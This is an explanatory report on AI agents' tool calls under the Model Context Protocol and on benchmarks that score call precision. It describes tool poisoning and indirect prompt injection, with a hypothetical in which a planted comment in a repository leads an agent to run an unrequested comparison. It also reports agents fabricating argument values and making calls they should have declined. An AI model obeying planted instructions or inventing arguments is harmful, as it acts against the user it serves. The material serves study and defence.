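# The Precision of AI Agents' API Calls and the Security Risks of Malformed Parameters

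## How an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to other software, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as querying a database, sending an email or changing a file. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call (also called a function call or API call), a structured message that names a tool and gives values for the tool's parameters. A parameter is a named slot that the tool defines, and an argument is the value that the model puts in it. The host is the application that runs the model, shows it the available tools and forwards its calls to the tool server, the program that carries them out.

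"Precision" has two meanings in this field. In the ordinary sense, it means exactness, or calling the right tool with the right values in the form the receiving program expects. In model evaluation, call precision is the share of a model's calls that are correct. A model that makes ten calls and gets eight right has a precision of 80 percent, even if it failed to make other calls the job needed. Recall is the share of the needed calls that the model made correctly, so if the job needed sixteen calls, the same model has a recall of 50 percent. Benchmarks differ in what they count as correct.

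Wrong arguments are a security risk because the tool server acts on them. While a wrong word in a chat answer misleads a reader, who may notice it, a wrong argument goes into a program that opens files, sends requests or runs commands. Someone who can choose the argument can use the agent's access to do any of these things.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets hosts discover and call tools offered by tool servers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024. The fifth version came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's announcement, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), reported over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. This is the company's own figure, and it is a poor measure of the number of users because automated builds also download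 such kits. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version.

Agents that don't use MCP work in much the same way. The model still gets a list of tools and answers with a tool's name and arguments, but the host's own code does the job of the tool server.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a developer, Ana, keeps a project in git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their files. She asks her agent how her working copy differs from `main`, the project's primary branch. One of the agent's tools, `git_diff`, compares versions and returns the lines that differ.

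The life of the call begins before Ana types anything. The host sends the tool server a request for its list of tools, and the server returns an entry for each one, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema. The schema is a machine-readable description of the tool's parameters, with their types, required fields and constraints. For `git_diff` the entry is short:

```json
{
  "name": "git_diff",
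  "description": "Shows differences between branches or commits",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "repo_path": { "type": "string" },
      "target": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["repo_path", "target"]
  }
}
```

Here `repo_path` is the folder that holds the project, and `target` is the branch or commit (a saved version) to compare with. Glama's *git_diff*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the code of the official git server. That server requires the same two parameters and accepts an optional third, the number of unchanged lines to show around each change.

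The host then places these entries in the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next words. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, point out that the model receives only this metadata and not the tool's code. `git_diff` describes neither of its parameters, so the model has to work out what `target` may hold from the parameter's name and the tool's one-sentence description. Shi and colleagues collected the metadata of 1,856 tools from 100 highly ranked MCP servers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that the parameter descriptions were empty or uninformative for about 10 percent of the tools. For 77 percent, the parameter descriptions included some constraint on use. The descriptions of the tools themselves were less detailed, and 65 percent gave only the basic function.

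Ana's question now enters the same context. The model selects `git_diff` and generates the tool's name and arguments as JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The host recognises this stretch of output as a call, parses it and forwards it to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "git_diff",
    "arguments": {
      "repo_path": "/home/ana/shop",
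      "target": "main"
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also includes a field, omitted from the example, with the protocol version and the capabilities of the host's connector. The model supplies only the tool's name and the two short strings in `arguments`, and the rest of the message is a wrapper around them.

On the server, a piece of code called a handler looks up the tool's name and passes the two arguments to the function that does the work. In the official git server, that function first rejects any `target` that starts with a hyphen, since git could interpret it as an option, and then checks that the value names something in the repository. It runs the comparison only after both checks pass. The server returns the result as text that starts with "Diff with main:", followed by the changed lines. The host adds this text to the context, and the model either answers Ana or makes another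 call.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which sets out the current rules, divides failed calls into two kinds. An unknown tool name or a malformed request causes a protocol error, which the host may or may not show to the model. A date in the wrong format or a number out of range leads to an ordinary tool result with an error flag and an explanation. The host should pass this result to the model so that it can correct the argument and try again. Many wrong arguments therefore lead only to one extra round, provided that the server detects them.

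Long tasks chain many such calls, and the arguments of one often come from the results of another. The July 2026 version of the protocol relies on this more than earlier versions did. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that this version removed sessions, so a server can no longer use the connection itself to identify which shopping basket or database transaction a call concerns. Instead, the server returns an identifier, and the model has to copy it into each later call. Developers are advised to treat the identifier only as a name and to check on every call whether the caller may use it. Without that check, a miscopied or planted identifier could give the caller access to someone else's basket.

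### What a schema can and cannot express

MCP tools describe their parameters in JSON Schema, a notation for specifying which JSON values a program will accept. The keyword `type` sets the kind of value, such as string, integer or object, and `required` lists the parameters that a call must include. `enum` lists the allowed values, so a parameter for output format might accept only "text" or "html". `pattern` gives a template that a string must match. For example, the pattern `^[0-9a-f]{40}$` on `target` would accept only a full forty-character commit identifier, so it would reject the branch name `main`. By default, a schema allows parameters it doesn't mention, so a developer who wants to reject invented ones must set `additionalProperties` to false.

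JSON Schema exists in several versions, and MCP did not at first specify which one applied. Hungerford (2025), in *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect for MCP*, reported validation failures between clients and servers that assumed different versions, and proposed 2020-12 as the default, which MCP now uses. Since July 2026, a tool's schema may use any keyword of that version, including those that combine several schemas into one. However, older hosts may fail on schemas that go beyond the basic keywords, so developers cannot count on every host to apply a tight schema.

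Software can check these rules, and a call whose arguments satisfy them is schema-valid. Any two strings satisfy the schema for `git_diff`. If the model sends the number 42 as `target`, the call breaks the schema. If it sends "the main branch", the call is schema-valid, but git returns an error because it has no version by that name. Both values are malformed arguments, which are values that either break the schema or fit it but are not the kind of value the receiving program expects.

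Suppose the model instead sends `develop`, the name of another existing branch. The call passes the schema check, and git returns a valid comparison with the wrong branch, so Ana sees no error message. Permission is a separate matter. If she asks for changes in the payroll department's repository, the model may write exactly the call she wanted, but the company may still have a rule against it. A schema check therefore establishes only that a call fits its schema, not that it means what the receiving program expects, does what the user wanted, or is permitted.

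### What MCP standardises and what it leaves to implementers

MCP specifies the format of messages in fairly fine detail. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that when a call travels over the web, the tool's name appears both in the message and in a header that network equipment can inspect, and the server rejects the request if the two names don't match. But *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protocol does not enforce conditions on what a call means, set a privilege boundary around the tool, or ensure that the tool's code matches its description.

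Under the Model Context Protocol, servers must validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. Hosts should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and should display the arguments before sending them, so that the user can catch a data leak. However, according to the standard's own overview, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, and developers have to build the consent screens and access controls themselves. Sun and colleagues observe that real servers often run with direct access to local files, processes and the network, and that in such deployments the agent is responsible by default for constructing safe arguments.

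A tool server can also attach annotations to a tool, which are short labels describing its behaviour. The official `git_diff` tool is labelled "read-only" and "not destructive". Annotations help a host decide when to ask for confirmation, but the server's developer writes them and nothing verifies them. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls every annotation a hint that hosts must distrust unless they trust the server. Most tools have no annotations; Shi and colleagues found them on 325 of the 1,856 they examined.

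### Who else can influence a call

Ana typed one sentence, but by the time the model writes the arguments for its tool call, the context also holds a lot of text from other people, and any of it can affect what the model writes.

Some of the text in the model's context comes from whoever runs the tool server. The description of `git_diff` is in the context of every conversation where the tool is available, even if the model never calls it. A dishonest developer can put instructions in that description, which is called tool poisoning. The list of tools may also change over time, so the description Ana looked at when she installed the server may differ from the one her agent gets a month later.

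An agent also takes in text from the material it works on. When it summarises a web page, sorts an inbox or follows the setup notes of a software project, it reads whatever the writers of those documents included. Results of earlier calls are a less obvious source, because they reach the host from a tool that the user trusts. The output of `git_diff` consists mostly of lines from the project's files. Even if the official server is trustworthy and Ana installed it herself, any contributor to the project could have written those lines, and on a public project that can be a stranger.

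A person would easily keep these sources apart, obeying Ana and treating a comment in a file as something to read. The separation is much weaker for a language model, because the host joins the operating instructions, the tool descriptions, Ana's question and all the results so far into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which the model computes. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Hosts insert markers to show where the user's turn starts or a tool's result ends, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the training produces only a tendency, which can fail on an unusual input. MCP doesn't address this, because the protocol doesn't cover how an application manages its context.

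A careful programmer sends a database the query and the user's values through separate channels, so the database never interprets a value as part of the query. A language model, however, receives instructions and data through the same channel. A developer can't simply block tool results from influencing later arguments, because the agent is designed to use them. If it finds a file name that Ana needs in one result, it has to be able to use that name in the next call. This also lets an instruction that a stranger has planted in a result influence later calls.

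Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model in the chat and tries to make it disregard its operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, file or tool result, and the model follows them. The victim is then usually the user, who may never see the hidden text. Sun and colleagues consider both routes. They assume an attacker who may control a chat message or any text that the agent has to process, but who does not access the server or intercept messages on their way to it.

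In Ana's case, a stranger might have added a comment to one of the project's files that asks any AI agent reading it to run a comparison in a different repository on her machine. Her own correct call brings the comment into the model's context. If the model complies, it writes a second `git_diff` call with two well-formed strings, a folder that exists and a branch that git recognises. The server cannot tell from those strings that Ana never asked for the second comparison.

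## How the precision of a tool call is scored

A benchmark for tool calls gives a model requests and tools, then compares the model's output with a reference call treated as correct. This comparison can produce several measures, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

### The measures, and a set of calls on which they disagree

In this invented example, Ana's agent has two tools, `git_diff` and `git_log`. The second lists recent commits and takes a whole number, `max_count`. Both tools also need the project's folder, which the agent always gets right. Ana makes six requests, and neither tool can help with two of them.

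| Ana's request | Reference calls | The agent's calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare my copy with `main` | `git_diff`, target `main` | `git_diff`, target `main` |
| List the last five commits | `git_log`, max_count 5 | `git_log`, max_count "five" |
| Compare my copy with each of the four release branches | four `git_diff` calls | one `git_diff` call, for one of the release branches |
| Compare my copy with `staging` | `git_diff`, target `staging` | `git_diff`, target `production` |
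| Who approved last week's release? | none | `git_log`, max_count 20 |
| Book me a train to Leeds | none | none |

The agent made five calls, while the reference has seven. Two of the five were correct: the comparison with `main` and the one with a release branch.

| Measure | Formula | Ana's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool-selection accuracy | requests where the model named the right tools ÷ requests that need a tool | 4/4 = 100% |
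| Argument accuracy | calls with every argument right ÷ calls to the right tool | 2/4 = 50% |
| Schema validity | schema-valid calls ÷ calls made | 4/5 = 80% |
| Call precision | correct calls ÷ calls made | 2/5 = 40% |
| Recall | correct calls ÷ calls needed | 2/7 = 29% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 33% |
| Correct abstention | requests where no tool fits and the model made no call ÷ requests where no tool fits | 1/2 = 50% |

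Recall is lower than precision here because the agent skipped three of the four release branches. An agent that makes only the easiest calls can reach 100 percent precision while leaving most of the work undone. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

Schema validity is 80 percent even though three of the five calls are wrong. Only the call that has "five" instead of a number breaks the schema, while the comparison with `production` and the unneeded `git_log` call pass.

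Publications define these measures differently, so two figures with the same name may not be comparable. If an evaluator scores each argument instead of each whole call, the argument accuracy of Ana's agent rises from 50 to 75 percent, because the agent gave the right folder each time. If the evaluator includes the requests that need no tool, tool-selection accuracy falls from 100 to 83 percent.

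### How BFCL matches a call with its reference

Gorilla, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, released an early benchmark of this type, APIBench, in May 2023. According to Steel.dev's *Tool use benchmark*, APIBench has 1,645 tasks, which ask for calls to three public collections of machine-learning models. It was designed to expose hallucination, where a model makes up details of the interface it is calling. API-Bank, from the same year, also tested whether a model could select an interface and fill in its arguments. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) criticises the early benchmarks because they often judged success only by whether the syntax matched, which doesn't establish whether the agent did what the user wanted.

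The Berkeley group's later benchmark, BFCL, is now the usual reference for tool calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the field had no standard test because it is hard to judge when a call is valid and hard to collect varied functions from real use. Their scorer compares calls as syntax trees without having to run the functions, so it can cover thousands of them.

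Inspect Evals' *BFCL* reproduces an item in which a die lands on six 60 percent of the time, and the user wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model can call one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes two integers, `n` for the number of trials and `k` for the number of successes, and a decimal number, `p`, for the probability of success. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. BFCL grades this particular item by running the call, but the item is simple enough to show how the syntax-tree check works:

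1. The checker parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, the structure that a programming language builds from a line of code before running it. The function's name is at the root, and each named argument has its own branch, so spacing and the order of the arguments no longer matter. Output that doesn't parse fails immediately.
2. The checker compares the function's name with the one in the reference. The names must be identical, including capital letters.
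3. It checks the parameters. A call without `p` fails because a required parameter is missing, and a call with an extra `sides=6` fails because the function has no such parameter.
4. It checks the types. `n=20` passes, but `n="20"` fails because the value is a string.
5. It compares each value with a list of accepted answers. For the dice question, each list needs only one number. Text often needs more: for a question about humidity in Miami, the list for the location has "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL".

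A call has to pass every step. *APIGen* (2024) describes the checks on names, required parameters and types. *UniACE* (2026) also requires the number of calls to match when a request needs several. It rewrites the rules of BFCL's fourth version as instructions for a language model judge. The Miami list comes from *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025).

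This method's main advantage is that it gives the same verdict every time. *Notation Matters* (2026) rated BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because BFCL avoids the cost and varying verdicts of a language-model judge.

Researchers who use BFCL or its method still make choices that affect the score. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports a structural score, which covers function and parameter names, separately from an exact match that includes the values. It also uses a model to repair broken JSON before scoring. This helps to show whether the call was otherwise correct, but a host may be unable to forward the unrepaired version. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) is stricter about form, counting a request as failed if the model's command causes a syntax error. It is more lenient about values, which it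 converts to a common form before comparing them. Its accuracy is the share of requests for which every required call is present and correct. As worded, that rule doesn't penalise extra calls, but the rule in *UniACE* does.

BFCL also tests whether a model refrains from calling a function when none of the available ones can fulfil the request. The functions are usually related to the topic of the request. In an example from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a user asks about traffic laws in Texas and the model wrongly calls `lawsuit_search`. Three fine-tuned models made this type of error on 6, 11 and 17 of 240 such requests.

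A model that makes calls accurately may still fail to decline when it should. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) started from a model that scored 95.5 percent on BFCL's simple Python calls. After training intended to make it decline when the tool it needed was absent, its rate of correct abstention on user-contributed requests fell from 74.4 to 66.4 percent. In the sampled failures, models picked the function closest in topic and made up arguments the request hadn't supplied. BFCL always offers a function with a plausible name, so the cue the model had been trained on never appeared.

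### Later versions and recent scores

The first version of BFCL had over 1,700 items, according to *Hammer* (2024). It covered single calls, a choice among several functions, and requests that needed several calls at once. Most of its categories used Python, but others covered Java, JavaScript and web interfaces.

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the official software package's page, describes three later versions of the benchmark. Version 2 added "live" functions and requests contributed by companies and open-source developers. Version 3 added multi-turn conversations and multi-step tasks. Version 4 added tests of web search, memory and how much a model's performance depends on format. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a public copy of the project's code, dates these versions to August 2024, September 2024 and July 2025. Version 4 was still the latest as of the package's March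 2026 release.

A 2026 offshoot, *BFCL Audio*, has about 6,200 spoken requests with accents, stumbles and background noise. Noise made every system worse, and even the best one lost about 10 percent. A system that mishears "Austin" as "Boston" can write a well-formed call that books the wrong flight.

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026), a paper about another benchmark, includes an August 2026 comparison of large models on BFCL. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an accuracy of 74.9 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro 73.7 and GPT-5.4 68.6. These figures come from the paper's own runs, not the official leaderboard. Comparing overall BFCL scores from different sources requires care because the official software counts every skipped category as zero, so a partial run can make a model look much worse than it is.

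An overall score also combines easy and hard tasks. Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still struggled with memory, dynamic decision-making and long tasks.

### Correct calls that the matcher rejects

The main objection to exact matching is that it fails calls a person would accept. To test this, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor had a language model reword 200 single-turn BFCL requests without changing the meaning. One of the researchers checked 50 of the new versions by hand and found no change in meaning or values.

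The rewording of the humidity question changed "Miami,Florida" to "Miami,FL". Agents then gave the location as "Miami, FL", which most people would accept, but the checker rejected it because that spelling wasn't on the list of accepted answers.

Scores fell for all nine models. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 96.5 to 82.5 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the least, going from 91.5 to 84.5 percent. The losses ranged from 8 to 19 percent of the original scores. The paper reports an 11 percent loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the scores in that row of the results imply 17 percent, so the row is unreliable.

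Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report that 70 to 90 percent of the errors were mismatches in argument values, and they concluded that the scorer caused most of the failures. The range is better read as an upper limit on the share of failures the scorer caused. They sorted the errors by type but didn't rescore the calls with a more tolerant checker, so some of the mismatches may be values that the agent got wrong.

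Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, did run such a second scoring. They built their own checker after studying the calls that BFCL's checker rejected, and found five recurring problems:

- It compares lists item by item, so it rejects a correct set of values in a different order.
- It expects every parameter in the reference call, even if the model left one out because the tool's default was already right.
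- It treats differences in capital letters, spacing, punctuation and date format as errors.
- It can't handle arguments that contain further structured data.
- It can't always tell whether a list of lists means several acceptable answers or one nested value.

BFCL's checker and a new, more tolerant one scored the same GPT-5.3-chat answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL items. The score was 84.13 percent with BFCL's checker and 86.73 percent with the new one. The new checker accepted 67 of the roughly 373 answers that BFCL's had rejected, fewer than one in five, and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted.

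That is far below the 70 to 90 percent in the paraphrase study, and the most likely reason is the wording of the requests. BFCL's lists of accepted answers fit its original requests fairly well, but much less well once someone rewords the requests or uses the checker on other data. On xLAM-60K, a separate set of 60,000 items, the same model scored 17.35 percent with BFCL's checker and 82.32 percent with the new one. A low score from exact matching can therefore mean that the model is poor or that the answer list is too short, and someone has to read the rejected calls to find out which.

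A more tolerant checker can accept a wrong value. When two strings of several words differ, Agarwal and colleagues use a small language model to compare their meaning, and they accept the pair if the similarity is at least 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. They don't apply this test to single words, which makes sense for tool calls because a branch name, file path or account number with one wrong character may refer to something else.

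### Running the call and checking what changed

Scorers can also avoid the wording problem by running the call and checking the result. In BFCL's dice item, the scorer checks whether the model's call returns exactly the same result as the reference call.

Scoring a call by running it requires a working copy of the function. Agarwal and colleagues considered this infeasible for most of their data, which included thousands of different functions, many of them private services run by other companies. Running without an error is also weak evidence that a call was right. While building their benchmark, Xu and colleagues tested removing the check on whether a result was relevant to the request, and the share of bad examples that got through rose from 0 to 78 percent. The calls in those examples were schema-valid and ran without an error, but they returned the wrong kind of information.

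Tasks with several steps are harder to score because different series of calls may lead to the same correct outcome. BFCL's multi-turn tasks run in simulated environments such as a file system, and the scorer compares the state of the environment at the end of each turn with the expected state. An agent that makes a failed call and corrects it in the same turn can still pass, although the failed call would lower its call precision.

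τ-bench (2024) and its successor, τ²-Bench (2025), use a similar method to test customer service agents. The agent has to follow the company's policies while it talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that read and change a database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. τ²-Bench can also check particular actions and what the agent told the customer.

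Grading by final state can fail correct runs and pass incorrect ones. Some benchmarks compare hashes, short values computed from the whole database, so a harmless difference in one field can fail an otherwise correct run. The grader can also pass an agent that did nothing, if the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. For example, if a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, an agent that explains the policy and an agent that crashes on the first message both leave the same database, and only a separate check on the conversation could tell them apart.

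Vaghasiya and colleagues measured how often such problems affect the verdict. Three experts reviewed 496 completed tasks from BFCL, τ²-Bench and two benchmarks for MCP agents, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5 percent. This figure is not limited to state-based grading, because the two MCP benchmarks use language models as judges. Those judges were also inconsistent. On LiveMCPBench, one of the two MCP benchmarks, 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores between 57.9 and 76.8 percent. The exact rate of disagreement may not hold elsewhere, because the audit tested only one model on each benchmark and Vaghasiya and colleagues were presenting their own benchmark as a better alternative. But if graders are wrong this often, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

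### PluginEval's all-or-nothing rule

PluginEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, uses a language model to judge calls against a reference. It has 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 need a tool and 500 are designed to trigger a call the model shouldn't make. When a request needs tools, the model succeeds only if it calls every required tool and gets all the arguments right.

The judge first matches the tools by exact name and then decides whether the arguments mean the same as those in the reference. It may accept other spellings and number formats, but it is strict about time, so a range of dates doesn't match a single date. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

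- Recall = requests completed correctly ÷ requests that need a tool
- Accuracy = (requests completed correctly + requests correctly declined) ÷ all requests

This recall is stricter than the one in Ana's example, which counted each correct call. Under PluginEval's rule, only her comparison with `main` clearly succeeds, so her agent's recall is 25 percent. The judge might well decide that "five" means the same as 5, which would raise recall to 50 percent, even though a tool server that expects a number would reject the call.

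On the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest recall of the five models, at 67.6 percent, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest, at 49.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of argument errors, at 17.1 percent. Its main weakness was failing to call a required tool, which happened on 33.7 percent of the requests that needed one. Claude Opus 4.6 missed far fewer tools but made a wrong call on 29.1 percent of the requests it should have declined. A developer couldn't learn from a single score whether to work on tool selection, arguments or abstention.

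The mix of requests also strongly affects recall. When the researchers raised the share of easy requests from 40 to 60 percent, the recall of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 67.6 to 82.3 percent.

Three human reviewers checked 300 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94 to 97 percent of them. Agreement was lower for argument errors, at 88 to 93 percent. It is harder to decide whether two values mean the same thing than whether a call is missing, and the reviewers didn't always agree with each other about which values matched.

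### Comparing a provider with the official API

Moonshot AI uses some of these measures to check whether other companies are running its Kimi models correctly. Those companies can run the models on their own machines because Moonshot publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users were reporting strange benchmark results and couldn't tell whether the model or the provider's software was at fault. Moonshot's vendor verifier sends a fixed set of requests to a provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's official API.

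EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a version with 2,000 requests and two main measures. The first, trigger F1, covers only the decision to call a tool. It treats the official API's decisions as correct:

F1 = 2 × both call ÷ (2 × both call + only the provider calls + only the official API calls)

Suppose the official API calls a tool on 1,000 of the 2,000 requests, and the provider also calls one on 1,000, but only 730 of the requests are the same. The trigger F1 is then 0.73, which is roughly the verifier's threshold for an acceptable provider, even though the two disagree about whether to call a tool on 540 requests. The threshold probably has to be well below 1 because the model chooses its words partly at random, so even two runs of the official API would differ somewhat.

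The other measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the provider's tool calls whose arguments satisfy the schema. It can reveal software that damages the model's output, for example by cutting off the end of a JSON object.

Neither measure checks whether the provider picked the right tool or the right values. If the official API compares Ana's copy with `main` and the provider compares it with `production`, both calls fit the schema and the provider gets full marks. If the official API makes an unnecessary call, a provider that avoids it loses points. The verifier therefore measures how closely a provider matches the official service.

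### Permission and harm

None of the measures in this section tests whether a call was permitted or safe. A reference call represents what the user asked for, so a forbidden call, such as the one to the payroll repository, can still score as correct.

Tau-bench and τ²-Bench come closest to testing whether a call is permitted, because their agents have to follow a company's policies. An agent that grants a forbidden refund fails because the database ends up in the wrong state. But a call that only reads data doesn't change the database, so an agent could look up another customer's address and still leave the database in the expected state. Only a separate check for that action would detect the lookup.

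The scores also give the same weight to errors with very different consequences. Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent that orders 1,500 shares of a stock instead of 150, and another that sells when the user wanted to buy. A syntax-tree matcher counts each of these as one failed call, the same as a correct date in an unexpected format.

Extra calls matter most for security, because an attacker who plants instructions in a document often wants the agent to do something in addition to the user's task. The rule that *UniACE* takes from BFCL fails a request if the agent makes any extra call, even a harmless duplicate. PluginEval's rule can still count an agent as successful if it completes the user's request and also calls another tool for the attacker. Security researchers therefore measure the attack success rate separately in tests that include an attacker.

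## Where inaccurate calls come from and how they add up

Two agents with the same call precision can make very different errors. One may produce broken JSON that its host rejects at once, while the other writes well-formed calls with the wrong account number. The kind of error determines which software can detect it, and an undetected error can cause more errors in later calls.

### Kinds of error

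Ana's two tools, `git_diff` and `git_log`, are enough to illustrate the main kinds:

| Error | Example | What can detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented tool | a call to `git_compare`, which doesn't exist | the list of tools |
| Wrong tool | `git_log` when Ana wanted a comparison | knowledge of Ana's request |
| Missing argument | `git_diff` without a `target` | the schema |
| Wrong type | `max_count` "five" | the schema |
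| Wrong value | `target` `production` when Ana said `staging` | knowledge of Ana's request |
| Fabricated value | `target` `v2.0` when nobody has named a release | a search of the conversation and earlier results |
| Unparseable output | a JSON object without its closing brace | the parser |

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies errors by when software can detect them. A program can find an invented tool, a missing argument or a value of the wrong type by comparing the call with the list of tools and their schemas. The paper also includes an error that this comparison misses, in which the model calls a real, high-risk tool with valid arguments at a step where the host has not made that tool available.

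The categories can overlap. In *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, reviewers could give one failed run several labels, such as a bad plan and a wrong value.

A fabricated value differs from other wrong values because the model had no basis for it. Suppose Ana asks what has changed since the last release but doesn't name it. The schema requires a `target`, so the model may write `v2.0` because release names often look like that. The guess may be right, but the model should have looked up the release or asked her. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of them, on a test called NoisyToolBench, found that models tend to make up a plausible value when a request lacks a required one. The review links this to training, in which language models learn to predict a likely next token.

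### How often each kind occurs

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, broke down the errors of 18 open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights. Each model answered the same 750 single-turn BFCL items. The results for six of them, in percent of all items, were:

| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Wrong type | Missing argument | Invented tool or parameter | Unneeded call | Unparseable |
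| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 89.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4 | 85.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1 | 7.2 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 13.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 22.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 52.1 |

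The weakest models mostly got the form of the call wrong. More than half of gemma's answers didn't parse, and Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong type in over a third of its answers. A wrong value was the most common error for all but one (Phi-4) of the 14 models the researchers considered reliable enough for further analysis. BFCL's checker rejects some correct values, so the true share of wrong values is probably somewhat lower.

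Accuracy varied widely by programming language. The same 14 models got 89 to 98 percent of the simple Python calls right, but only 53 to 65 percent of the Java calls and 42 to 76 percent of the JavaScript calls. The best model overall, watt-tool-70B, scored 97.5 percent in Python, 65 in Java and 74 in JavaScript. The test had 400 simple Python items, 100 in Java and only 50 in JavaScript, so small differences between models in Java or JavaScript mean little. The gap between Python and the other two languages is much too large to be due to chance.

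These shares depend on the test. In 550 of the 750 items, the model had only one function to choose from, so it had little chance to pick the wrong one. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that wrong tools and redundant calls were the most common errors, while wrong types and made-up parameters were consistently rarer. It also found that models differ in how readily they act. Grok-4 had a refusal rate of 3.7 percent and a wrong-tool rate of 24.1 percent, while the rates for Gemini 2.0 Thinking were 24.6 percent and 8.0 percent.

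Even a strong model can make malformed calls when its tools are unfamiliar. On *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per task at the second of four difficulty levels. It was also the only model tested that often formatted its calls incorrectly.

A schema can't detect a wrong value of the right type, so Yeats and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity at the end of a call and estimate whether the call is wrong. Given one wrong call and one correct call, most of the probes ranked the wrong one as more suspicious over 80 percent of the time. But when set to catch 90 percent of the errors, the probes also flagged about a third of the correct calls from the 70-billion-weight models and more than half of those from models with about 8 billion weights. That is too many false alarms to block calls automatically,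 though a host could use a probe to decide which calls to check again.

### Errors that come from the software around the model

Granite-20b-code, one of the four models that Yeats and colleagues set aside, got only 38 percent of the simple Python calls right but scored 91.5 percent when it had to choose among several Python functions, which should be harder. Almost a third of its answers across all the items didn't parse. The most likely explanation is a problem with its output format, since the model could evidently choose a function and fill in its arguments.

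A tool call's format depends partly on the serving software, which runs the model. This software converts the conversation and the list of tools into tokens, generates the answer and extracts any tool calls from it. A fault at any of these steps can look like a mistake by the model. NVIDIA therefore sorts failures in tests of its serving software, Dynamo, into parser faults, model behaviour, deployment problems such as timeouts, and mixed cases that someone has to inspect.

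Moonshot's vendor verifier shows how much this layer matters. Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025 for one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, include these:

| Service or software | Tool calls | Schema-valid calls | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot's official API | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 2,097 | 99.0% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.5% |
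| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.2% |
| Parasail | 2,108 | 1,837 | 87.1% |

Fireworks had no schema errors but made 13 percent fewer calls than the official API. Moonshot's own faster version made 1,984 calls, only 26 more than the standard one. These results are almost a year old, and the providers may have fixed their faults since.

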